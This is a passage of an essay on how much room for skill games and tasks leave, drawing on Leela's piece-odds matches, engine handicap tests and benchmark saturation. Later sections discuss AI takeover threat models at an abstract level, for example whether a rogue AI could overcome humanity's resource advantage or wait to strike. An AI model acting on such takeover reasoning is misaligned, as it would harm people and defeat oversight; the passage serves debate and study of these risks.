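Navara and Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster rated 2687, are almost equally strong, so the bot's scores against them can be compared. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of both matches. At three minutes plus two seconds a move, the contempt version scored 25% against Navara. The trained network scored 80% against Liang in December 2024. By Elo's formula, the bot improved by about 430 points in nine months, though the two scores come from only six and ten games.

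### Why the bot searches so little

The trained network plays best with a shallow search. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman hosts the odds bots on his home computers and tunes their settings. In the TalkChess thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2025) explains that "searching deeper just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". The engine then picks the move that would last longest against an engine such as Stockfish.

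The earlier example with moves X, Y and Z, where s was the chance that the opponent finds the right reply, helps explain this. As Leela examines more positions, its search concentrates on the opponent's best replies, which in effect raises s. In a lost position, every move scores zero once s reaches 100%, so the search no longer scores a clever trap above a useless move.

The developers therefore looked for the best search size by testing the bot against engines that imitate grandmasters playing fast games. At knight odds, searching 15,000 positions a move worked best, but they chose 20,000 to be safe, which takes about a second per move. At queen odds, they used only 800.

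Uri Blass, another member of the forum, objected that a search is badly designed if searching more makes the results worse. He said it should estimate how likely each reply is and use those probabilities to calculate the expected score. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better search for odds games. The developers later made the bot search further once its position was no longer lost.

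Ordinary engines assume that the opponent will find the best reply. In the thread where Kaufman (2024) announced Liang's match, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Blass points out that they will give up a rook to avoid a checkmate the opponent might have missed, as the Soviet program Kaissa once did. Against a strong engine the sacrifice would prolong the game, but against a person it may throw away the program's only real chance.

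### How much time changes the result

Kaufman (2024) reports that Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, had won 1 game, drawn 14 and lost 62 against the knight-odds bot with ten minutes plus three seconds a move. In January 2025 Benjamin played it again over eight games, with an hour plus 30 seconds a move, and won the match 4.5–3.5, with two wins, one loss and five draws (Kaufman, quoted in Blass, 2025).

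By Elo's formula, Benjamin went from about 370 points behind the bot to about 40 ahead. The match was only eight games long. Benjamin won two of the three games on the first day. The developers then raised the bot's search to 30,000 positions, and he won none of the remaining five.

The table collects the main knight-odds results. Times are minutes for the game plus seconds a move.

| Opponent | Time | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
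|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 (contempt version) | 5+3 to 3+1 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Liang, December 2024 | slower than 3+2 | 0, 3, 1 | 38% |
| Liang, December 2024 | 3+2 | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Benjamin, before the match | 10+3 | 62, 14, 1 | 90% |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Nakamura, 2025 | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |

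Fabiano Caruana was second on FIDE's list when he played. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, did better than others in the world's top 50, who had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version of LeelaKnightOdds, without a win, as Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Kaufman suggested that knight odds would be roughly fair for Nakamura with a time limit of 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move.

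### Larger handicaps

Nakamura then played the bot at rook odds, again in blitz, and lost 9.5–4.5. He had expected the larger handicap to help him more, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He also had White in eight of the 14 games, although the side giving odds normally moves first.

A slower test followed in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move for the players. The bot moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Prize money for wins and draws gave the players a reason to try hard. In 31 games at rook odds, the bot won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166, so its performance rating was 2321, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports. (A performance rating is the rating at which a player would be expected to get the score achieved.)

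Beating the bot required very accurate play. Lichess uses Stockfish to score a player's accuracy as a percentage, and nobody won with less than 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%. The bot usually reduced its disadvantage bit by bit in complicated positions until one serious mistake by the player made the game close, and then won through the player's smaller mistakes.

The bot did much better in blitz, even against much stronger opponents. From February 2025, it played grandmasters in the world's top 50 at rook odds, winning 39 games, drawing 11 and losing 9, for a performance rating of 2909. From both sets of results, the project estimates that humans at rook odds play about 600 points worse in blitz than in slow games, compared with the usual estimate of about 500. It estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

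We can't convert missing material into rating points at a fixed rate. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* values a knight at three points of material and each point at roughly 70 rating points, so a knight would be worth 210. A bot that breaks even with 2600-rated players when giving them knight odds would then be rated only 2810 with all its pieces, about the same as Carlsen, which is far too low. The 70-point figure may work for comparing one handicap with another, but the first missing piece must be worth much more than it implies.

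In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes a game, so he allowed an extra second a move. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was above 2700, eventually won the prize 20–14, after losing more than he won on his first day. Nobody else scored even over a full attempt at that speed, and the runner-up lost 32–25. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) notes that beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average. The bot often blocked the position, and players had trouble winning without giving back material.

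Leela Chess Zero's early post *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the queen-for-knight bot at about 2250 on Lichess's scale in rapid games, which are slower than blitz. After the challenge, Kaufman thought a blitz rating of about 2800 was fair. Part of the increase is due to the faster speed, which favours the bot.

A double-knight challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with three minutes a game and no added time. The prize was for the first player with a winning record that included at least ten wins. Kaufman expected winning it would take another player of about Xiong's strength, though he admitted he could be wrong.

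### How far to trust these results

Most of the spectacular scores come from blitz. Whittington (2026), a chess programmer, complains in *Queen for Knight challenge* that these results prove nothing because people make "dumb errors of blindness" at such speeds. Kaufman replied that the bots' ratings should be several hundred points lower in slow games. He also compared a strong grandmaster in blitz to a player rated 2200 with half an hour. If he is right, the blitz games show roughly how the bots would do against that 2200 player, but not how they would do against a grandmaster with enough time.

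The slow events were small. If the games were independent, random variation alone gives the Jerusalem performance rating of 2321 a 95% range from about 2220 to 2460. That rating may also understate how well the bot did, because twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

The blitz scores also depend on how tired the players were and who chose to play. Nakamura planned to play three games but continued in the hope of a second win, which he didn't get, and at one point lost ten in a row. Anthony Wirig, who had earlier played Komodo at knight odds, made 169 attempts without a win, according to a post in the thread where Restrepo (2025) discusses his own games with the bots. People who play that many games at a sitting don't play them all at their best. However, players who kept returning had more chances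 to learn the bot's habits.

The project reports most of these results itself, and the person who tunes the bots often writes the reports, but the games are public, so others can check them. Kaufman once wrote that an anonymous grandmaster had lost 5.5–4.5 to the bot in slower games. Blass looked up the games and found that one of the losses was a blitz game, which left the slower games tied at 4.5 each. Kaufman accepted the correction.

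### Headroom in chess, or skill at exploiting mistakes?

Graham Laight argued in Whittington's thread that a bot giving queen-for-knight odds can't win or even draw without a human blunder. This is true by definition if the starting position is lost for the bot, so any points it scores are points its opponents gave away. In Jerusalem the bot scored 22 points in 31 games at rook odds, so the players gave away at least 22 points, even though they had 90 minutes each. Grandmasters in the top 50 gave away at least 44.5 points in 59 blitz games. An error-free player would have won all 90 games, so people still have a lot of room to improve at chess.

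Stockfish is stronger than Leela in even games, but a member posting as cbash says in the thread on Liang's match that Leela with contempt was already significantly better than Stockfish at knight odds. Kaufman reports that the trained bots do far better at odds than any normal engine, at least against programs trained on human games. If giving odds only required general strength, Stockfish should do better than Leela. But nobody has trained a Stockfish network for odds games, so the difference may come from the training rather than from a limit of that kind of engine.

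In the thread on Nakamura's rook-odds match, a forum member, M. Ansari, said that the bot plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, which works against people but probably not so well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed. He argued that the bot is right to avoid even exchanges against anyone, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In his tests, a person rated 2500 and a humanlike bot of the same strength did about equally well when receiving odds.

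Those tests make it unlikely that the bot relies on human problems such as tiredness or a slip of the hand. But the humanlike bots learned from human games, so they may also have learned human misjudgements. A better test would use opponents that were not trained on human games, such as Stockfish with a few milliseconds a move, adjusted to the same strength. If the trained network still did better than normal engines against these opponents, it would be exploiting weakness in general.

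Opponents can exploit the bot in turn. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* reports a win against it with a 250-year-old opening line. Pablo Restrepo locks the pawns and then moves his king back and forth. He drew 5 of his 14 blitz games at rook odds with this or a similar method, and one of them lasted 125 moves. Each draw gave up a theoretical win, since he started a rook ahead, but he still scored better than most people would by trying to win.

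Kaufman expects the odds bots to keep improving much faster than is possible in standard chess. There is some reason to believe him, since the trained network alone brought a large gain and the search is still being adapted to lost positions. But these gains come from exploiting human opponents' mistakes. An engine can get better at that without making fewer decisive errors in even games, so progress at odds isn't evidence that engines are far from perfect play.

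### Giving one engine more time

A handicap match between engines avoids the problem of human weakness. In 2021 the engine-testing site Rebel 13 played Stockfish 14 against itself from balanced openings, giving one side more time. The table shows the results, calculated from the site's scores and draw rates.

| Seconds a move | Slower copy wins | Draws | Faster copy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 4 | 13.4% | 83.4% | 3.2% |
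| 2 against 8 | 15.0% | 83.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 against 16 | 24.0% | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| 8 against 16 | 8.8% | 89.2% | 2.0% |

In the last row, 89% of the games are draws, but the copy with more time wins more than four times as often as it loses. The high draw rate reduces its lead to 24 rating points, but the wins and losses still show which copy is better.

The first three rows provide the kind of test suggested earlier for AlphaZero. The copy with two seconds a move is the same player each time, but it lost 13% of its games to the four-second copy and 24% to the 16-second copy. If its opponents had punished every error and created equally hard problems, it would have lost about the same share to each. The weaker opponent must have let errors go unpunished or put the two-second copy under less pressure. Draws between similar players therefore hide errors that a stronger player can turn into wins.

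Rebel 13 concludes that engines still have plenty of room for improvement. That is clearly true at one or two seconds a move, but the gain from doubling the time shrank at longer times. Doubling Stockfish's time from one second to two added 38 rating points, and doubling it from eight to sixteen added 24. Fruit 2.1, an engine rated about 2700, gained more than 110 points from every doubling. The matches are also five years old, and both copies had the same network, so the results would not reveal any misjudgement they shared.

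### Unbalanced openings

Unbalanced openings, which the engines play once with each colour, help to separate engines of similar strength. Suppose that engine A makes a losing error in 1% of games from the normal starting position and engine B in 2%. A then scores 50.5%, and it takes about 1,200 games to distinguish that from an even score with reasonable confidence.

Now suppose they start from an opening in which Black can barely hold the draw. A loses 20% of its games with Black and B loses 40%, while White never loses. B still errs twice as often as A, but A's score rises to 55%, and about 80 games are enough to detect the difference.

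If an opening is so bad for Black that the game is completely lost, each engine wins with White and the pair of games ends level, as it would after two draws. *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that this happened in games 5 and 6 of the season 20 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, where White won both. More decisive games are not enough to separate two engines, because the engines also need to get different results from the same side of the same opening.

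Leela won the TCEC season 17 final in 2020 by 52.5 to 47.5 (glbchess64, 2020, *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report*). *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* credits the chosen openings with producing many decisive games and giving both engines chances to show their strengths. Even so, the final score implies a lead of only 17 rating points. The score also measures skill in selected positions, and a different selection could have widened, narrowed or even reversed the lead.

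### Handicap stones in Go

Go players usually measure a gap in strength with handicaps. The weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones on the board before White's first move. If two players win equally often when Black starts with three stones, they are three stones apart. The same method measures how far a professional is behind a program.

We can convert handicap stones into points. In an even game, White receives about seven points as compensation for moving second. If that is fair, having the next move is worth seven points, and letting the opponent have it loses fourteen. Each extra handicap stone is therefore worth roughly fourteen points, and a two-stone start puts Black about 21 points ahead.

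If a professional with a two-stone handicap breaks even against a program, the professional must give away about 21 points a game more than the program does. This is a minimum for the professional's distance from perfect play, because the program gives points away too. The result doesn't show how many points the program gives away, and measuring its distance from perfect play in stones would require a perfect player to give it a handicap.

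The number of stones also depends on the opponent. The researcher who learned the ring attack beat KataGo after giving it nine stones. He won by exploiting a single weakness in the program, but the handicap alone would place him far above every professional.

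## Does a low ceiling in a game imply a low ceiling elsewhere?

People who disagree about how far AI could surpass humans often argue from games. Some point to noughts and crosses, or to the draws between chess engines, and conclude that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Others reply that the world leaves far more room for skill than any board game does.

### Arguments for a low ceiling

A child who has learnt to play noughts and crosses well can draw with any opponent, even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. Intelligence helps in this game only up to a low threshold, and sceptics ask how we know that the world is different.

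A thought experiment makes a similar point without an opponent. In a universe that consists of a white room and a heap of children's building blocks, a mouse can do nothing of note. A chimpanzee can throw the blocks around and stack a few, and a person can build towers, walls and perhaps a crude house. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could hardly do more, because the person can do nearly everything the blocks allow. We can more or less list what blocks allow, but nobody has such a list for real materials. For most of history, sand would have looked almost as limited as the blocks, and people now make computer chips from it.

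The chess version of the argument starts from the Elo formula, which predicts that a player rated 1,000,100 would score 64% against a player rated 1,000,000. Two such players would surely draw every game, so no engine can ever earn a rating of a million. Sceptics add that Carlsen is closer to Stockfish than to an ordinary person. Taken at face value, the ratings support this. He is 846 points below Stockfish and 876 above the post-pandemic median tournament player, and most people are much weaker than that player. But Stockfish would still beat him in nearly every game.

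In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI could take control of the future from people. AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if the task leaves ample room for improvement above the human level. Grace considers it an open question how much room there is in the tasks that will matter. Her own guess is "a lot, but it isn't obvious".

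Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses or solving a Rubik's cube, have little room for improvement because people already come close to a known best result. In others, people already get most of the possible value. If today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, no designer can make one more than about 5% better. In still other tasks, improving performance quickly becomes intractable. For example, Grace expects that AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

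Grace expects a lot of room for improvement in tasks where doing the work twice as fast is twice as good and thinking time is the bottleneck, and in tasks that people do by clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one could have predicted that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. As another example, Grace notices that she thinks about macroeconomics using her intuitions about water. She also mentions chess as a task in which perfect play might be far above anything yet seen, though she doesn't know. The question seems unsettled, since estimates of a perfect player's rating differ by thousands of points.

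Contests are harder to classify. A better competitor can keep beating a worse one, so there may be plenty of room for improvement, but if all sides improve together, nobody ends up with more than before. Grace imagines superhuman prosecutors facing superhuman defence lawyers, so "everything is as it was".

A low ceiling in one game is no reason to expect low ceilings everywhere, so each task has to be judged separately. But anyone who claims that AI will vastly surpass people has to show that the tasks that bring power leave room to improve on human performance.

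### Arguments for a high ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, wrote the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) against the idea of a ceiling just above the human level. In it, a small-town chess player called Mr Humman believes he has reached the top tier of the game. He knows about forks, skewers and pawn formations, and can't think what else there could be to learn. A visiting International Master beats him while editing an essay and playing two other people. Humman admits the master is faster, but can't imagine how the master's moves could be better. Later he argues in the same way that no mind could really be smarter than a human one.

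Tessa, the young woman who argues with him, replies that this reasoning would also prove that a person can't be smarter than a squirrel. She adds that the width of a woman's hips limits the size of the human brain, which has to run on twenty watts. These constraints should make us doubt that the human brain is near the limit for "brains the size of large buildings running off nuclear energy".

The physical comparison is a good reason to doubt that human thinking is close to the best possible, but it doesn't show how much better thinking would improve results, which is the question the white room raises. Humman's mistake about chess may be the more useful part of the story. A player who can't see what a stronger player does differently will have trouble judging how much skill is left to gain, as did the grandmasters who drew with each other before engines overtook them.

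The master tells Humman that the possibilities of chess, though endless, are "not as wide as the Earth". The master says that one player can simply be better than another at chess, but that Humman surely knows many things outside chess that the master doesn't. A wider world leaves more to discover, but it also makes it harder for one person to be better than another at everything. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the same comfort about superintelligence. Tessa worries that an economy designed by a superintelligence would have no use for people at all.

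*Rich domain*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, explains more exactly what makes the real world richer than a board game. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it thoroughly enough to find all the best strategies and don't know enough about its workings to easily prove that some event or goal is out of reach. The entry arranges examples on a spectrum from noughts and crosses through chess and Go to the internet and the real world. It ranks noughts and crosses played in the real world as richer than Go played as an abstract game, because a real player can bribe or drug the opponent, or alter the board when nobody is looking.

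Chess is too large to search completely, but its rules guarantee that no sequence of legal moves beats an error-free opponent from a drawn position. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a war or an election. We therefore can't rule out a winning strategy there by analogy with chess, though the lack of a proof doesn't mean that one exists.

Even a rich world could have a low ceiling if it were too unpredictable. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that uncertainty builds up the further ahead we forecast, until more computing power no longer helps. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add about 20 more.

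Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits are real but points out that people may be far from them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest described by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants estimated probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. The contest used Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the stated probabilities, on a scale where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

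By the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37. Someone who always gave the right answer a probability of 65% would score about 0.25, and 57% would give a score of 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81%. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Easier questions may explain some of the improvement in the second year, but they can't explain the gaps between people who answered the same questions.

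Sotala also reviews research on how people become experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters get quick, clear feedback on their decisions. Intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right, and they are on a list of professions whose experts perform badly. If the experts in a field have stopped improving, the cause may be poor feedback rather than a limit on how well the task can be done.

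Some limits on forecasting do seem to come from the world itself. Tetlock had earlier spent 15 years studying long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such long-term forecasting is impossible. They asked how anyone could have foreseen the course of the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The two sets of results are compatible if there is real room for skill to improve political forecasts over months and very little over decades.

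Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence and possibly master domains that are now too hard for people. He also thinks an AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The forecasting results support the first conclusion much better than the second. They show that it is possible to forecast better than the average forecaster, but they don't show how much better than the best forecaster it is possible to be.

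### Can a head start beat a smarter opponent?

Real contests rarely start level, so how much intelligence a side needs also depends on what each side starts with. The AI safety educator Robert Miles compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in going into details because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger titotal tested that reasoning in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing odds games against Stockfish 14.

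titotal's rating was about 1100 on FIDE's scale, according to an online calculator. The Elo formula gives such a player about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an even game. titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played against Lichess's strongest setting, which let the engine think for one second a move.

| Stockfish started without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A queen | Nine wins in ten games |
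| Two bishops | Wins in about half the games |
| A rook | No win until about the 50th game |
| A knight | Heavy losses in every game |

With an extra queen against Stockfish, titotal simply tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every chance. Exchanges increased the relative advantage from 30% at the start, when the usual count gave titotal 39 points of material against 30, to 50% once all the bishops and knights were gone, when it was 27 against 18. An extra rook helped much less than two extra bishops, although the usual count puts them only one point apart, because a rook starts in the corner and takes a long time to join the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

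titotal drew the lesson that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's militaries while still depending on people for its electricity. titotal also conceded that the experiment reveals very little about what would count as a queen's advantage in such a conflict. Secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the smarter side.

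An advantage is also worth less to someone who can't use it. titotal quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, who later ran Leela's odds bots. Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800 and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal used to lose to their father even when he played without his queen.

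Later engines showed how much the results had depended on Stockfish. Like other ordinary engines, Stockfish doesn't set the traps that would work against an amateur. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a player rated around 2100 in fast games on Lichess describes beating Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try. The same player was "getting crushed" by LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela trained to play without its queen, even though that is a larger handicap.

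The handicaps in organised matches also grew. Komodo gave its opponents a knight at an event several years before a similar one in Jerusalem in 2025, where Leela Chess Zero's bots gave strong players a rook and still took most of the points in slow games. titotal's general claim still holds, because a player with only a king can't checkmate. But nobody could have worked out from games against Stockfish how large a handicap a better-prepared engine could overcome.

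Some critics argue that we can learn almost nothing about how large an advantage people would need against an AI in the real world from the handicap at which an amateur can beat Stockfish. Chess pieces don't change sides, both players see the whole board, and neither can build new pieces. An engine can't put off the game until its position improves, whereas an AI that expected to lose might wait. Other differences favour people, who might be able to switch off an AI but can't win a chess game that way. The critics are right that we can't carry the numbers over. But the games do refute the claim titotal set out to test, that a smarter opponent wins whatever the starting position.

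Grace raises a related doubt about how much individual intelligence achieves without other resources. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the world. The difference comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over many lifetimes. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of his time, joined it. Grace suspects that AI systems would be very good at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, so this doubt applies mainly to a single AI slightly smarter than a person and much less to a large population of such AIs.

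### When does a ceiling set by draws carry over?

A drawn game limits a stronger player only under four conditions:

1. **The score is bounded.** A chess player can't do better than checkmate, and an opponent who avoids checkmate has taken away half of the available point. If the stronger side could keep adding to its score, holding out would not cap its gains.
2. **The sides start in balance.** If one side starts with a decisive advantage, correct play leads to a win and there is no draw to hold.
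3. **The rules are fixed.** Otherwise the stronger side can look for a way to win that the weaker side has not prepared for.
4. **The weaker side can find the moves that hold.** A draw that exists in theory is no protection to someone who can't find it.

Noughts and crosses on paper meets all four conditions. Chess between two top engines roughly meets them too, if the starting position is a theoretical draw. When Stockfish plays Carlsen, the game, the starting position and the rules are the same, but the fourth condition fails because he can rarely find all the moves needed to hold the draw. The argument from draws to a low ceiling therefore fails even within chess. Similarly, superintelligences that drew with each other would have little to win from each other, but people could still lose to any of them.

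A criminal trial resembles chess in some ways. The score is bounded, since the court either convicts or acquits, and the starting balance varies by case. Skill could decide the verdict in a close case, but it may make no difference when one side has overwhelming evidence, much as it makes none when a strong player has an extra queen against an equal.

The rules of a trial are only partly fixed. A lawyer can offer a deal, challenge the evidence, look for another witness or ask a higher court to reinterpret the law. The fourth condition depends on who has access to the better lawyer. If both sides improve by the equivalent of 800 Elo points, the formula still predicts an even contest, so the improvement might not show up in conviction rates. If only the prosecution improves by that much, the formula predicts that it will win 99% of the cases that were previously even. Grace's scene involves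 matched prosecutors and defenders, so it gives no reason to expect even contests when only one side improves.

She also argues that it is often fairer to compare an AI agent with people who have AI tools of their own. Correspondence chess supports this. Its top players can consult engines and draw nearly all their games, although none of them could hold those positions unaided. People can meet the fourth condition by relying on tools, as long as the tools are about as good as their opponent's and they have time to use them.

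A mathematician **proving theorems** has no opponent who could force a draw or undo a valid proof, so the conditions about a balanced start and a weaker side don't apply. A fixed list of theorems has a maximum score, but mathematicians can always pose more problems.

No procedure can decide every mathematical statement, and some theorems have no proof short enough for anyone to write down. These limits come from the problems themselves, and you can't tell how close two mathematicians are to them from how often they both solve the same problems. Perfect players always draw at checkers, but that result is itself a mathematical theorem, which Schaeffer's group took about 18 years to prove.

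### Does chess show diminishing returns to computing power?

The computer scientist Ed Felten made an argument from chess that doesn't rely on draws. He was responding to the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he observed that computing power had grown by about 60% a year and that chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Yet the Elo ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years.

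Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like this, so that a machine with intelligence I improved at a rate proportional to log I. After a time T, I would grow roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it, and thought that people who predict an intelligence explosion should have to explain why it doesn't.

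But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. Felten put the growth in computer ratings at about 50 points a year. Against an opponent who stays the same, this linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the ratio, which is multiplied by about 1.33 each year and about 5,600 over 30 years.

Readers raised this objection, and Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that one could exponentiate every rating without changing any prediction, and called the resulting scale ExpElo. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A reader answered that results only rank players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably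 correct for chess.

Evenly spaced classes are convenient, but that is a weak reason to choose a scale when the question is whether machines can speed up their own improvement, because the answer depends on the scale. Suppose a machine improves at a rate proportional to I^k, where I is its measured ability. Growth is slower than exponential if k is below 1 and explosive if k is above 1. Measured in odds, the chess record corresponds to a k of about 0.6, counting only the growth in hardware. In Jones's experiments with Hex, programs gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, which multiplies the odds by about 18 and gives a k of 1.25. Both games show roughly straight lines in Elo, but on the odds scale the Hex results predict an explosion and the chess record does not. Playing strength in either game also doesn't measure how good a machine is at designing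 machines.

Felten also expected chess ratings to level off on any scale within a few years, because Regan's work suggested that perfect play was rated only around 3600. In 2020, Stockfish 12 gained about 130 points over its predecessor, more than two years' growth at the old rate, though that figure comes from games between engines and may not be comparable with the ratings on his graph. If ratings do level off because engines have stopped making errors, that will show that chess has no room left for improvement, not that extra computing power adds less and less skill at tasks where improvement is still possible.

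For tasks such as image recognition, Felten thinks that the error rate is a more natural measure. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* supposes that a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W. With an error rate e, the average decision is worth

R − e(R − W)

If people are wrong 5% of the time, replacing them with AI can add at most 5% of the difference between R and W. Suppose the AI's error rate halves every year after it matches people's. Half of the possible gain would then arrive in the first year and seven-eighths within three years, so value would rise suddenly and then increase very little.

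This ceiling applies to a decision that stands alone. Felten acknowledges that better performance on one task may make others more effective, and that effect can be large in long tasks. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds less than one percentage point to the share of right answers. But if a task takes 1,000 steps and any uncaught error ruins it, the same cut raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%.

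## How can a limit of the test be told from a limit of ability in AI?

Developers mostly measure AI systems with fixed sets of questions. A system's score can stop rising because it already answers nearly all of them correctly, because correct answers to faulty questions are marked wrong, or because the task involves chance events that even an ideal forecaster would often fail to predict. Good systems then get similar scores, much as draws keep the ratings of strong chess players close together, but the systems may still differ in ability and have plenty left to learn.

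### Running out of questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means the best systems now score too close to the maximum for the test to show which is better.

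The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems. A system that solves 98% of such problems fails twenty times as often as one that solves 99.9%, but on this test their scores would differ by less than one problem on average.

Mathematics still has unsolved problems that could be used as a test. In a run with a fixed budget, the same model solved only 2 of 68 open Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But open problems have no answer key, so somebody has to check every proof. A very low score also separates systems as badly as a very high one, since a rival that solved four of the 68 might just have been lucky. And the 66 failures don't show how much better a system could do, because some of these problems may have no proof that anyone could find.

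METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR said that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". That figure is only a minimum, like the rating gap of an engine that wins every game. Models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours might score about the same on these tasks.

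In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare researchers who test AI to climbers who reach what they thought was the summit and see a higher one behind it. The researchers then write a harder test. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the work that is easiest to test is rarely the work that matters most in a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, for example, but that is little evidence of how well it could practise law.

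### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real faults in software, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the full set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a system that wrote flawless code would score no more than about 84% on the full set.

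A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean greater skill, because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution, so it can score higher than a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the fix.

Epoch found errors in FrontierMath too. Its corrected version, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 system would have been marked correct on all of them without the errors, its true score would have been below 50%.

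Testers can look for faulty questions by checking those that many strong systems fail, especially if the systems give the same "wrong" answer. OpenAI started its audit with questions that systems often failed. This approach finds questions that are unfairly hard, but it misses tests that accept bad solutions, because the bad solutions are counted as successes.

### Error that no forecaster can remove

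Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, says that its test of AI forecasters avoids saturation because the questions can keep getting harder. That works only as long as skill still improves predictions on the harder questions. A fair coin toss is as hard to predict as any yes-or-no question can be, but skill doesn't help, so a test made of coin tosses couldn't distinguish better forecasters from worse ones.

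The Brier score shows how much of a forecaster's error skill could remove. Here it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), which is half the figure on the Good Judgment Project's scale. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

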